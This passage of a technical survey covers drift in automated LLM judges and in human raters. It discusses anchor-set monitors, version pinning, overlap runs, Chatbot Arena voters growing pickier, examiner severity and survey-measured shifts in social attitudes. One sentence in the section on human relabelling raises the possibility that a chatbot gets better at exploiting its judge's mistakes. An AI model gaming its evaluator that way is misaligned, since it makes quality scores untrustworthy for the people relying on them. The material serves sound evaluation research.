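Li proposes running two monitors side by side. The main one tracks the product. A cheap judge scores every reply, and a strong judge scores a random sample, 30% in the main experiments. The strong judge's scores are used to correct the cheap judge's, much as human labels corrected synthetic ones in the risk monitor described earlier. A separate betting test for each combination of topic and criterion, such as helpfulness in creative writing, checks for a fall of more than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The topics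 are tested separately because a drop in one can disappear in the overall average. In Li's simulations, tests that pooled the topics never detected a mild drop in a single topic.

The second monitor tracks the strong judge, using an anchor set of 200 items with human labels. After every fifth live reply, the current judge scores a randomly chosen anchor again. The monitor records:

gap = current judge's score − human label

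The baseline is the original judge's average gap over all the anchors. Further betting tests check whether the gap has risen above or fallen below it.

A change in the product cannot affect the anchors, because they are fixed items. Suppose people gave the anchors an average score of 3.6 and the original judge gave them 3.8, a gap of 0.2. If the chatbot starts writing worse replies, the judge still gives the anchors 3.8. If the judge becomes 0.3 points stricter, it gives them 3.5 and the gap becomes −0.1.

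This comparison doesn't require human labels. The labels never change, so a change in the average gap comes only from a change in the judge's average score. Stored scores from the original judge could serve as the reference instead, and might make the test less noisy if the two versions of the judge agree with each other more than with people. The labels are useful for checking whether the new judge is closer to human opinion than the old one.

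The two monitors together give one of three verdicts:

- None: neither monitor raises an alarm.
- Judge: the anchor monitor raises an alarm, either before the main monitor or no more than W items after it. The main monitor may also stay silent.
- System: the main monitor raises an alarm and the anchor monitor does not do so within the next W items.

W is called the guard window. With W = 300, the team waits for another 300 items after a main alarm before it blames the product. (A "system" verdict may also mean that customers are asking harder questions.)

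The rule has to wait because a stricter judge also lowers the live scores and can set off the main monitor. If the anchor alarm comes too late, the rule misclassifies the change as a product change, so the anchor monitor must accumulate evidence faster than the main one, or at least fall no more than W items behind. In one simulation, every judge score fell by about 0.25 and W was 50. With 50 anchors and one rescoring per 20 items, the rule made this error in 48 of 60 runs. With 200 anchors and one rescoring per five items, it never did. Using the strong judge more often on live replies makes the main monitor faster, so a team that does this may also need to rescore anchors more often.

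### Results for two judge changes

Li tested the method on simulated streams of 1,200 items, built from stored scores on two public datasets, HelpSteer2 (chatbot answers) and TL;DR (summaries of Reddit posts). The change came after item 300, and each condition had 60 runs.

In the first test, Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the strong judge. The new judge was slightly more lenient, by at most 0.07 on any criterion. The anchors detected the change in 60 of 60 runs on the chatbot answers, after a median of 498 items, and in 50 of 60 runs on the summaries. (A separate comparison gives 97% for the chatbot answers, probably because two alarms came before the change.) The rule never attributed the change to the product, partly because the main monitor is designed to detect only falling scores and a more lenient judge raises them. The test only approximates a silent update, since it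 swaps one named model for another.

In the second, harder test, Li kept the same model but told it to penalise every error and to choose the lower of two scores when in doubt. This lowered most scores on the chatbot answers by 0.04 to 0.15. The table shows how often the rule returned "judge".

| Guard window | Chatbot answers | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| 50 items | 91 of 120 | 115 of 120 |
| 150 items | 102 of 120 | 119 of 120 |
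| 300 items | 110 of 120 | 120 of 120 |

The strict prompt lowered scores more on the summaries, by 0.10 to 0.23, so the anchors detected it sooner. (The paper's text gives the last result as 240 out of 240, but its table has 120 runs.)

The product also got worse in half of these runs. Li still counts "judge" as the correct verdict in those runs, because scores from a changed judge are no longer reliable evidence about the product. A team that gets this verdict still has to recalibrate the judge and check the product again. The main monitor can also miss a drop in the product when the judge has not changed. On the chatbot answers, it correctly reported the drop in only 41 of 60 runs and raised no alarm in 17 of the other 19.

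The simpler alternatives did worse than the anchor test, which had a false-alarm rate of 3%. The repeated z-test raised false alarms on 75% of drift-free streams, and in the runs where the judge changed, 16 of its 60 alarms came before the change. A Page–Hinkley test, with its threshold set on separate drift-free streams, raised false alarms on 8% of streams but detected the more lenient judge in only 8% of runs.

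A call to the cheap judge costs an eighth as much as a call to the strong judge, so the method costs about 0.125 + 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.625 times as much as using the strong judge on every reply. Li reports 0.64, rising to about 0.7 with the longest guard window. A cheaper version cost 0.21 times as much but missed most drops in the product. At Li's prices, the strong judge costs $1.56 per 1,000 replies, so the method saves about 56 cents per 1,000. Labelling 200 anchors could easily cost a small company more than the method would ever save, so the main reason to use it is to find out what changed.

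### Changes that anchors can miss

Li's test tracks the judge's average score, but a judge can change in other ways. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three open-weight judges score the same machine-learning research proposals. Each update changed the scores differently and needs a different remedy.

| Update | Change in scores | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
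| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | Higher for weak, average and strong proposals, by about 0.3 standard deviations overall | Adjust the scale |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | Lower by 0.80 standard deviations for weak proposals, higher by 0.43 for strong ones | Rescore old items with the new judge |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | The same score for 93% of proposals | Do not use the new judge with this prompt |

Gemma's average score changed by only 0.11 standard deviations, so a test of the average could easily miss the update. Gemma 4 agreed with human reviewers better than the other five judges did, so a large change in a judge may be an improvement. The new Mistral judge still wrote a specific explanation for each proposal, so someone who read a few would probably not have noticed the problem.

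Anchors may also differ from live cases. When GPT-5.5 replaced GPT-5.4, scores fell by 0.45 standard deviations on Zhang and Yang's 48 anchors but 0.73 on 220 other proposals. For Gemma, the anchors overstated the change. This problem can't arise in Li's simulations, because the anchors and the live items come from the same dataset. In a real shop, the mismatch would probably grow as products and customers' questions change.

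Zhang and Yang found that about 24 anchors were enough to diagnose a working judge, as long as they included both good and flawed proposals. Li needed 200 to detect a shift of 0.07 reliably. The number a team needs therefore depends on the smallest change that matters to it.

The anchors may also end up in a new judge's training data. If their human labels do too, the judge may reproduce them and seem to agree with people more than it does on live cases. Qwen 3.6 could identify 29% of the proposals and Qwen 3.5 could identify 12%, and the two versions' scores differed more on the proposals that Qwen 3.6 recognised. This is weak evidence of an effect, because the recognised proposals were also older and better, but it is still a good reason to keep anchors and their labels private.

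Anchors also can't show that human standards have changed, so Li recommends relabelling them periodically.

### Pinning the judge's version

A team can avoid many judge changes by pinning the version, which means requesting a dated model instead of a general name that the provider redirects to newer models. It should also keep the scoring prompt and settings fixed. Delaying an upgrade often does little harm. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, found no significant accuracy gain from any successive MiniMax release between M2 and M2.7. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) also found no consistent improvement when newer models judged search results.

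An unplanned upgrade to the judge can raise or lower scores. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured five updates to judges that scored student essays. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave 133 fewer points than Sonnet 4.5, or about two thirds of a grade step on each of five criteria. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite gave 125 more points than its predecessor.

Pinning a model version doesn't guarantee the same behaviour, because a provider can change the software, hardware or instructions around the model. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) notes that a fixed version may still run with a different system prompt or length limit. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compared a pinned Claude model's answers in June and August. By August, one component of its bias had halved, another was exactly the same, and the model had started to refuse two questions.

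Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, developed a cheap check for such changes. It works as follows:

1. Send the model the single letter "x" every hour and request one token (a word or part of a word) in return.
2. Record the log probabilities that the model assigns to the most likely tokens.
3. Compare each token's average over the last 24 requests with its average over the previous 24.

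They monitored 189 endpoints (models offered by particular providers) for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, or about one per endpoint every 14 months. None occurred at OpenAI's 19 endpoints, and 34 affected open-weight models, which several companies may host. At GPT-4.1 prices, the check costs 14 cents a year.

No provider confirmed a specific change, and some of the changes may not have affected a judge's scores, so an alarm from this check is best treated as a reason to rescore the anchors. Only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, which gives access to many providers, returned log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) offers a method that needs only the output text.

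Even an unchanged judge can give different verdicts on the same item. According to *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), repeated runs changed about 5% of verdicts for one of two successive Claude Sonnet versions and 15% for the other. Pinning also doesn't prevent loss of agreement, so a pinned judge can become outdated as the cases change.

### Running the old and new judges together

Providers eventually retire old versions, so most teams will have to replace a pinned judge at some point. Before they do, they can have both judges score the same recent replies. Suppose the old judge gave last week's replies 4.2 and the new judge gives this week's 3.9. If the old judge gives this week's replies 4.1, the fall splits into two parts:

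3.9 − 4.2 = (4.1 − 4.2) + (3.9 − 4.1)

The first part, −0.1, comes from the chatbot or its customers' questions, because the same judge scored both weeks' replies. The second part, −0.2, comes from the change of judge, because both judges scored the same replies. The sizes of the two parts could differ if the new judge rescored last week's replies instead, since a judge may be stricter about some kinds of reply than others.

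An overlap run needs no human labels and uses live cases, so it avoids the risk that anchors are unrepresentative. But it works only if the old judge is still available, so it is unsuitable for silent changes. A team that stores its replies and scores can partly work around this limit by having the current judge rescore some old replies, which serve as recent anchors.

The team should score each reply more than once to separate a version change from random variation. In Zhang and Yang's study, replacing GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5 changed 27% of the top-rated proposals, but scoring the proposals twice with GPT-5.5 also changed 18%. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026) cites a study of model updates in which single runs missed 42% of the items that had reliably changed and wrongly flagged 25% of those that had not.

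It also helps to keep the judges' full outputs. In one experiment by Yang and colleagues, the software recorded a vote for answer A whenever it could not read the judge's first verdict. The researchers had not stored the original responses, so they couldn't tell how much of the result came from this rule.

If the new judge is only stricter or more lenient, the team can convert old scores to the new scale. In the GPT-5.5 example, a conversion based on the anchors reduced disagreement from 33% to 19% about which proposals passed a fixed threshold. If the new judge ranks the proposals differently, a conversion that preserves the order of the scores can't correct that.

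### Correcting scores with new human labels

A team can also estimate the product's current quality without first finding out whether the judge changed. It has people rate a random sample of current replies and applies the same correction as the risk monitor described earlier:

corrected score = judge's average on all replies − average of (judge − human) on the sample

If the judge accepts 80% of replies overall, and its acceptance rate is 5 points higher than people's on the same sample, the corrected rate is 75%. If the judge then becomes stricter, its error in a new sample changes too, and the correction adjusts for the change.

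*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the variance of this estimate for accept-or-reject verdicts. Let n be the number of replies with only a judge's verdict and m the number with human labels. If the judge accepts a share p of replies, people accept a share q, and they disagree on a share d, the variance is:

p(1 − p)/n + [d − (p − q)²]/m

In the example, the standard error is 2.3 points with 5,000 judged replies, 200 labelled ones and 10% disagreement. It would be 3.1 points with the human labels alone, so the judge helps. But with 25% disagreement, the standard error rises to 3.6 points, and the team would do better to use only the human labels.

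*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes a refinement that gives a less accurate judge less weight, so that in large samples the estimate is never worse than one from human labels alone. This guarantee can fail with very few labels, and the paper's software requires at least 15.

The correction is slow to detect small changes. If each week's estimate has a standard error of 2.3 points, the difference between two weeks has a standard error of about 3.2 points, so a fall must exceed about 6 points to be significant at the 5% level. The same anchor labels work every week, but the correction needs new labels because an old sample would subtract the old judge's error from the new judge's scores. Fiedler warns that the proposed diagnostics would not detect a mismatch between the labelled sample and live responses. Lee and colleagues' correction also needs new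 labels if the judge's error rates change.

Together, anchors and new human ratings can distinguish three explanations, provided that only one thing changed and the change was large enough to detect:

| What changed | Judge's scores for new replies | Judge's scores for anchors | Human ratings of new replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot got worse | Fall | Stay the same | Fall |
| The judge became stricter | Fall | Fall | Stay the same |
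| People became stricter | Stay the same | Stay the same | Fall |

If several things change at once, the scores can have more than one explanation. Suppose the judge's scores for new replies rise while its anchor scores and the human ratings stay level. The chatbot may have improved while people became stricter, or it may have become better at exploiting the judge's mistakes. To tell these apart, the team could ask people to rate some old replies again.

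## Long-run studies of whether human raters change their standards

Corrections based on new human labels use people's ratings as the standard, but raters can change their own standards too. Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023), in *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, note that most language research based on human labels implicitly assumes the labels are stable over time. To test this, researchers need people to judge the same items again later.

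### 1.26 million votes on unchanged chatbots

On Chatbot Arena, a visitor writes a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models, and votes that one is better, that they tie, or that both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu analysed 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024. They included only pairs in which both models were fixed versions, meaning dated releases or models with published weights, and compared each pair with itself over time:

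probability of "both are bad" = the pair's own level + β × months since May 2023

Each pair's own baseline level accounts for any lasting difference in quality, so the arrival of better or worse models can't produce the trend that β measures. β was estimated at 1.71 percentage points a month, and the average share of "both are bad" votes was 17.1%. The trend is also visible without a regression. Fourteen pairs received at least 50 votes in each of mid-2023 and 2024, and the share of "both are bad" votes rose in all of them, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

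The figure of 1.71 probably overstates the pace over the whole period. When Chen, Zheng and Zhu estimated each month's level separately, the same pairs rose 17.8 points from May 2023 to August 2024, or about 1.2 points a month. The few pairs with votes spread over at least six months rose by 1.1 points a month. Voters cast 92% of the votes in 2024, when the rise was faster. The share also jumped by almost 9 points in the last week of data, during a surge in traffic. Gradually rising standards can't easily explain that jump, and without that week, β is 1.56.

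Meanwhile, the models on the site improved a great deal. An average model from August 2024 would score about 78% against an average model from May 2023, counting a tie as half a win. Yet "both are bad" made up 19.4% of all votes, including those on new models, at the start and 20.6% at the end.

### The acceptance threshold

Chen, Zheng and Zhu explain these votes with a simple model. A voter perceives the two answers as having qualities q_a and q_b, and accepts only answers that reach a threshold r. The vote is "both are bad" if:

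max(q_a, q_b) < r

Suppose a voter rejects both answers if neither meets a quality threshold, and otherwise picks the better one. If the answers have qualities of 5 and 6 out of 10, a voter with a threshold of 5.5 picks the second. If the threshold rises to 6.5, the same voter rejects both, although the second answer still seems better.

The share of rejections for a fixed pair of models can rise because r rises or because voters look more closely and notice more flaws, which lowers q. Chen, Zheng and Zhu call both "pickier", and the votes aren't enough to distinguish them. The answers could also get worse for reasons unrelated to the voters, such as harder prompts.

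The theory behind the study predicts that choices between two answers should be steadier than verdicts on whether they are good enough. A voter can choose between two visible answers without remembering any outside standard, whereas calling both bad requires one. The votes from January to August 2024 fit this prediction:

| Verdict | Average share | Change per month |
|---|---|---|
| Both are bad | 17.2% | +1.91 points |
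| One answer is better | 63.5% | −1.96 points |
| Tie | 19.3% | +0.05 points |
| Stronger model wins, among votes for one answer | 66.5% | 0.00 points |

The total change in the stronger model's share over these months has a 95% interval of −1.9 to +1.9 points. If voters had merely become careless, they would have picked it less often. The ranking was less steady in 2023, when there were few votes. The stronger model's share at one point fell 9.4 points below its May 2023 level, and it stayed 4 to 6 points below that level from December.

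### Did the voters change?

Chen, Zheng and Zhu repeated the analysis in many ways to rule out other causes. The table shows some of the results.

| Comparison | Monthly rise in "both are bad" |
|---|---|
| All votes on fixed pairs | 1.71 points |
| Adjusted for prompt language, content, difficulty and length | 1.57 |
| Easy English prompts with a single turn | 1.30 |
| Pairs of dated OpenAI or Anthropic models | 1.41 |
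| Models whose answers kept a stable length | 1.16 |
| Only changes between updates to the site's voting page | 1.03 |
| Same voter, seen over at least a month | 1.90 |
| Same voter and same pair, more than a month apart | 2.30 |
| Each voter's first recorded vote, by month of arrival | 1.25 |

The rise appears in every row, which is good evidence that it is real. The rows on individual voters also count against the idea that harsher voters simply replaced more lenient ones. But each "voter" is an identifier derived from a network address. Colleagues in an office may share an address, and someone who returns from a new address looks like a newcomer. The data therefore can't cleanly separate individuals who became harsher from newcomers who were harsher to begin with.

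The adjustment for prompts is limited because the public data contain no prompt text. The measured features, such as language and seven difficulty tags, explain only about 2% of the variation in votes on a given pair. People may have learned to ask questions that are trickier in ways the tags don't capture. If a complete description of the prompts could explain 10% of the variation, and the missing features mattered in proportion to the measured ones, the monthly rise would be about 1 point, and it would disappear only if prompts explained about 23%.

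The models may also have changed somewhat. Only 8 of the 40 models the researchers checked passed their test for stable answer length. Answers from Llama 3 70B, for example, grew by about 6% a month, perhaps because of new prompts or different settings. The trend among the stable models is smaller but still clearly positive.

If voters did become pickier, experience with better AI is a natural explanation. People were no harsher just after seeing a strong model, so the effect doesn't seem to be immediate. A slower effect is hard to separate from other steady changes over those months, because the average quality of Arena's models rose almost in a straight line. The data end in August 2024 and cover only people who chose to compare chatbots, so the study can't show whether standards are still rising or whether the wider public's standards have changed.

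### Removing a trend that all models share

A company that followed one fixed model on Arena would probably have concluded that it was getting worse. Of 18 models with enough votes, 17 had a significant rise in "both are bad". Chen, Zheng and Zhu corrected each model's results using only pairs that did not include it:

corrected share = observed share − rise over the same period in other fixed pairs

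If a model's share rises from 16% to 24% while the other pairs rise by 7 points, the corrected share is 17%. Across the 18 models, this correction reduced the average trend from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. Three models still had a significant rise and one had a significant fall.

This result shows that the models share the trend. A site-wide move to harder prompts would also affect every pair, so the result is not separate evidence that voters caused the trend. Whatever the cause, the correction helps a team tell whether its own model changed. The uncorrected share is still needed to tell whether people are satisfied today, so Chen, Zheng and Zhu recommend reporting both. They add that fixed prompts with stored answers would be a stricter reference than fixed models, which still receive new prompts. These stored items would work like the anchors used to check an AI judge.

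### Scientists who rated the same idea twice

Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked 63 Duke University researchers to rate seven research ideas in each of two surveys, typically about three weeks apart. Six of the ideas came from an AI system. The seventh came from a published paper and was the same both times, but participants did not know an idea would be repeated.

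The average rating of the repeated idea rose by 0.44 points on a 0–10 scale (95% interval −0.12 to 1.01), so the researchers who rated it became slightly more lenient, if they changed at all. Test–retest reliability was 0.59, where 1 would mean that everyone gave the same rating twice.

These two results measure different things. A rating can be split into three parts:

rating = the rater's lasting view of the idea + a shift shared by all raters + random error

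When the same person rates an idea twice, the change in their rating equals the change in the shift shared by all raters plus the difference between the two ratings' random errors. Averaging over many people reduces the random error but not the shared shift. Random error alone can cause low reliability, even if nobody's standards change.

The random part was large in this study. Individual changes had a standard deviation of about 2.2 points, so the average of 63 changes has a standard error of 2.2/√63, or 0.28. A study of this size would usually detect a shared shift of 0.8 points but could easily miss one of 0.4. A single researcher's change has to exceed about 4.4 points before random error becomes an unlikely explanation.

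The title's claim that scientific judgment drifts is not well supported. The average rise was significant under only one of eight ways of handling outliers. In a separate group of 24 people who rated all seven ideas twice, the average rise was 0.13 points, with an interval from −0.24 to 0.51. The weight participants gave to criteria such as originality and clarity also did not change significantly. The study does show that one expert's rating of a research idea is a noisy reference label. Even a judge that predicted each researcher's lasting view exactly would have a correlation of only about √0.59 = 0.77 with a single rating.

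Zhang and colleagues also adjusted an LLM evaluator to match the first ratings and used it to choose the AI ideas for the second survey. These ideas scored 0.29 points higher than the first set. After subtracting each person's change on the repeated idea, the researchers got a difference of −0.16 and concluded that the improvement was only transient. But the interval, from −0.77 to 0.45, includes both zero and the original gain of 0.29. Subtracting one noisy re-rating per person made the estimate too imprecise to support their conclusion.

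Some individuals may have changed their minds in directions that cancelled out on average. Two ratings per person can't separate this from random error, but varying the time between ratings could. Random error should be about as large after a day as after a year, whereas a gradual change in standards would make people agree less with their own earlier ratings as the gap grows. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, recommend measuring how well annotators agree with their own earlier labels, as well as with each other.

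*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) reports lower agreement between different annotators when more time passed between their labels. Agreement was 0.98 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect) when they labelled the same tweet within a minute of each other, and 0.33 lower when the labels were more than a day apart. However, the long gaps came mostly from later batches, when the annotators were under academic pressure, so hurried work could explain the difference.

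### Criteria that change during grading

Raters can also revise their criteria within an hour, because seeing examples helps them work out what they want. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) observed this in *Who Validates the Validators?*, where they asked nine developers to build automatic checks for the output of an LLM that had to list well-known people and organisations mentioned in tweets. The developers graded a sample of its answers as good or bad, and software chose the checks that best matched those grades.

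Five of the nine developers wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of bad answers, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two developers first required every item on the list to be a proper noun, but after seeing more answers, they wanted to require this only of most items. Another developer could not decide whether "Nike" was acceptable when the tweet contained only the hashtag "#Nike". One developer twice marked an answer as bad just to be consistent with earlier grades.

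Shankar and colleagues use the term "criteria drift" for changes in developers' standards as they grade. It differs from a trend in public standards, since each developer was still working out their own standard. But it has a similar effect on labels, because the first 20 grades may follow a different rule from the next 20. A judge fitted to all 40 would learn a mixture of the two. Regrading the early items once the criteria are clearer would fix much of this.

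Shankar and colleagues doubt that raters' criteria ever fully settle, because raters adapt them to whatever the model produces, and a new model may make new kinds of mistakes. That is plausible, but the study's sessions lasted only about an hour, so they can't show what would happen over months. The sample was also small, and the study did not follow the checks into deployment.

### Examiners and classroom observers

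Educational researchers have studied changes in raters for much longer, usually under the name "rater drift". The difficulty is that students can change as well as examiners. A standard statistical approach, the many-facet Rasch model, estimates both. In its simplest form, for a pass–fail task:

log-odds of a pass = student's ability − task's difficulty − examiner's severity

*A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift* extends this approach to severity that changes over time. But if all examiners become stricter by the same amount, the results look the same as if all students had become weaker. Examiners who mark two successive exams can link them only if their standards stay fixed, and *Accuracy of performance-test linking based on a many-facet Rasch model* notes that these standards often change.

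Yeates, Moult and colleagues (2022), in *Determining influence, interaction and causality of contrast and sequence effects*, used recordings to separate changes in examiners' standards from differences between students. During a practical exam at a British medical school, examiners scored videos of student performances in between live students. Some examiners saw a given video early in their session and others saw it late. On a scale from 6 to 27, examiners gave the videos an average of 19.9 early and 18.6 late. The performances were identical, so the difference must have come from the examiners.

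As on Chatbot Arena, examiners showed no sign of being harsher just after a strong performance. The full set of scores, most of them for live students, showed no trend over the session. Yeates and colleagues also review two earlier studies. Scores rose by 0.88% per exam station in one and fell by 0.14% in the other, but neither study could rule out changes in the students as the cause.

Over longer periods, the size of the problem varies. Casabianca, Lockwood and McCaffrey (2014), in *Trends in Classroom Observation Scores*, analysed ratings of lessons by 458 teachers. The observers' severity changed most in their first days but kept changing for nearly two years, and they did not converge on a common standard. Even so, these trends accounted for only a modest share of the variation in scores. Measurement Inc.'s *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment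 Program* describes a school testing programme in which essay raters became stricter on some traits and more lenient on others. The total effect on students' results was less than one point, on tests with score ranges of 432 to 582 points. (The company scores tests for a living, so it has an interest in this finding.)

Telling raters how severe they are may not make their standards more alike. In *"On the same page"?*, giving this feedback to doctors who examined medical students did not measurably reduce the differences in severity between the doctors. The doctors also estimated their own severity less accurately afterwards.

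If raters' standards change in different directions, averaging over more raters reduces the effect. On Arena, however, they moved in the same direction, so collecting more votes would only have made the estimate of that shift more precise.

### Absolute scores, comparisons and pooled labels

Suppose a developer fits an automated judge to people's 2023 verdicts on the fourteen long-running Arena pairs, so that it rejects both answers 15.5% of the time. If the judge applies the same standard in 2024, it still rejects both about 15.5% of the time, while people do so 23.3% of the time. The judge looks too lenient by almost 8 percentage points, although neither it nor the models have changed. Absolute scores should therefore be reported with their dates, and comparing scores from different years requires fixed items that people judged in both years.

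Evidence from 2024 suggests that paired comparisons are safer for ranking systems. However, they can't show whether the better answer is acceptable, and preferences between answers may also change. If people tired of a chatty tone, they would start to choose plainer answers. Arena's overall figure for the stronger model could still stay flat if this helped some strong models and hurt others.

Pooling training labels from several years is riskier when the labels are absolute than when they are comparative. Arena's voters rejected about a fifth of answer pairs in both May 2023 and August 2024, although the later models were much better. A classifier trained on all these verdicts without their dates could learn that the improvements don't affect whether an answer is acceptable. Including the date as an input would let it learn a different standard for each period. Training on choices between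 two answers would avoid most of the problem, because the same voter judges both answers on the same day.

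## Repeated surveys and what models know of changing norms

People who vote on chatbots or grade exams are not a random sample of the public. To find out whether a whole population's standards have changed, survey organisations ask a new random sample the same question every few years. Researchers can also use these surveys to test whether language models, which automated judges are built on, reflect such changes.

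### Forty years of answers in Britain

The National Centre for Social Research (NatCen) has run the British Social Attitudes survey since 1983. It regularly asks whether certain sexual relationships are wrong, with answers ranging from "always wrong" to "not wrong at all". Clery (2023), in *A liberalisation in attitudes?*, reports these results:

| Answer | 1983 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Same-sex relations are not wrong at all | 17% | 67% |
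| Same-sex relations are always wrong | 50% | 9% |
| Sex before marriage is not wrong at all | 42% | 78% |
| Sex outside one's marriage is always wrong | 58% | 57% |

Acceptance of same-sex relations in Britain has risen unevenly. NatCen's *British Social Attitudes* reports that opposition peaked around the HIV/AIDS scare of the mid-1980s. The Independent's *Acceptance of same-sex relationships slowing down in UK, report suggests* reports that 11% of respondents answered "not wrong at all" in 1987, and that much later the share fell from 68% to 66% in one year. With samples of about 3,000 people, chance alone could easily cause a two-point fall.

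The first two rows are a clear case of concept drift. The last row shows why making an old judge more lenient about everything would not bring it up to date.

### Replacement, changed minds and changed surveys

Because each survey interviews different people, a rise in acceptance doesn't show that anyone changed their mind. Older people die and younger people with other views reach adulthood, which researchers call cohort replacement. Its effect follows from a simple sum over generations:

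overall acceptance = Σ (generation's share of adults × acceptance within that generation)

Suppose half of adults belong to an older generation in which 20% accept a practice, and half to a younger one in which 60% do, so 40% of all adults accept it. Thirty years later, the older generation makes up 10% of adults, the younger one 50%, and a new generation with 80% acceptance the other 40%. Overall acceptance is now 0.1 × 20 + 0.5 × 60 + 0.4 × 80 = 64%, although nobody has changed their mind.

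Researchers compare the answers of people born in the same decade across surveys to separate generational replacement from individual change. Clery used this method on the statement that people who want children ought to get married. Disagreement rose from 17% in 1989 to 45% in 2022, but the views of each generation changed little, so replacement explains most of the rise. The increase of at least 20 points in every age group doesn't show that individuals changed their minds, because the people aged 18 to 24 in 2022 were not the people of that age in 1989.

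Each generation was more accepting of same-sex relations than the one before, and all generations became much more accepting from the 1990s onwards.

Replacement changes a population slowly. If new adults replace 2% of the population each year, they make up only 6% of it after three years. The share of people who described themselves as not prejudiced at all against transgender people fell from 82% in 2019 to 64% in 2022. Replacement can't explain an 18-point fall in three years, and it would have pushed the figure up, since younger people had more liberal views.

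Another possible cause is a change in the survey itself. British Social Attitudes moved online in 2020, between those two readings, and people may admit to prejudice more readily on a screen than to an interviewer. The move can't explain the long rise in acceptance of same-sex relations, most of which came before 2020. It did require a new format for the question about education, and Clery warns that the answers are not comparable with earlier ones. According to NatCen's *British Social Attitudes 43* (2026), the survey now invites people at random addresses to answer online and offers a telephone interview to those who can't or won't. To measure the effect of a change in method or wording, researchers can give the old version to a random half of the sample and the new version to the other half. Any difference between the halves beyond chance then comes from the version.

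Following each generation over time doesn't separate every cause of change. Birth year plus age equals survey year, so if every generation becomes more accepting by one point a year, the cause could be ageing or changes in society. A sudden change among people of all ages is easier to interpret. For example, acceptance of same-sex relations rose markedly around 2013, when Parliament passed the law allowing same-sex marriage.

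### Forty countries on a map of values

The World Values Survey has asked people in many countries about religion, family, politics and morals since 1981, in rounds called waves. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) used data from waves 4 to 7, which cover 1999 to 2023, to test whether four language models could reproduce changes in 40 countries. Fourteen of the countries took part in all four waves and the other 26 in three.

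The models received ten survey questions and estimated what percentage of people would choose each answer. There were three kinds of prompt:

- One described only "a population of adults".
- One named the country.
- One named the country and the year of a survey.

Daryani and colleagues asked the models each question ten times and averaged the estimates. They then placed the survey results and the models' estimates on a map with two axes. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from concern with economic and physical security ("survival") to concern with tolerance and participation ("self-expression"). A country's position on each axis is the average of its standardised answers to the relevant questions.

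Changes in the questionnaire could have distorted this comparison. Respondents choose up to five qualities that children should learn, from a list that grew from ten to eleven and later included good manners. Someone who picks good manners has one fewer choice left for other qualities, so obedience can be chosen less often even if people value it as much as before. Daryani and colleagues gave the models each wave's own list.

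When the prompt named only the country, all four models placed countries fairly close to their latest surveyed positions. The average error was 0.15 to 0.24 units, on a map where the average country is 0.40 units from the centre. Without a country name, the error was 0.49 to 0.62.

| | Gemini 3.6 Flash | Qwen3.6-Plus | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error for the latest survey | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
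| Countries whose latest survey was the closest match | 56% | 58% | 42% | 36% |
| Average lag | 4.5 years | 4.7 years | 6.0 years | 7.0 years |
| Median lag | 0 years | 0 years | 5.5 years | 6.0 years |
| Movement captured (median) | 56% | 68% | 58% | 45% |

The lag is the time between a country's latest survey and the survey closest to the model's estimate. Daryani and colleagues calculated it for the 36 countries that had moved by more than a minimum amount. The last row covers only the ten countries that moved in a clear direction, and shows the distance between a model's estimates for the first and last survey years divided by the distance the country moved.

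### How far behind are the models?

The measured lag depends heavily on when the surveys took place. India's last two surveys were in 2012 and 2023. If a country with those survey dates changed steadily between them, a model that placed it where it was in 2017 would be closer to the 2012 survey and get a lag of 11 years, while a model that placed it where it was in 2018 would get a lag of zero.

The lag also can't be negative, so a model that errs in both directions will have a positive average lag even if its placements are not systematically out of date. Errors that put a country nearer to an old survey add years to the average, while errors that put it beyond the newest survey count as zero. These errors matter here because at least twelve of the 40 countries moved less than 0.15 units per decade, which is no more than a typical placement error.

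Choosing one of a country's surveys at random gives an average lag of 1.5 waves if there are four surveys and 1 wave if there are three. Of these 36 countries, 14 have four surveys and 22 have three, so the average for random choice is (14 × 1.5 + 22 × 1)/36, or about 1.2 waves. Claude's average lag was 0.97 waves, but its 95% interval of 0.69 to 1.25 includes 1.2, so it was not clearly better than random choice. Gemini's average lag of 0.67 waves was clearly better.

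The direction of the errors doesn't suggest a simple delay either. Most countries moved towards secular and self-expression values, so an outdated picture would make them look too traditional and too concerned with survival. Claude and GPT placed countries slightly too far towards tradition, but also too far towards self-expression. These results are good evidence that the models don't reliably match the latest survey, but weak evidence that they lag it by any particular number of years.

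The models could be further behind the present day than the table suggests. Many of the latest surveys date from 2017 to 2020, and a model that matches one of them perfectly has a lag of zero even if the country has changed since. *ChronoCulture* (Saha, Khurana and colleagues, 2026) reports that Wave 8, which could show such changes, had not come out by October 2026.

### Direction, timing and reversals

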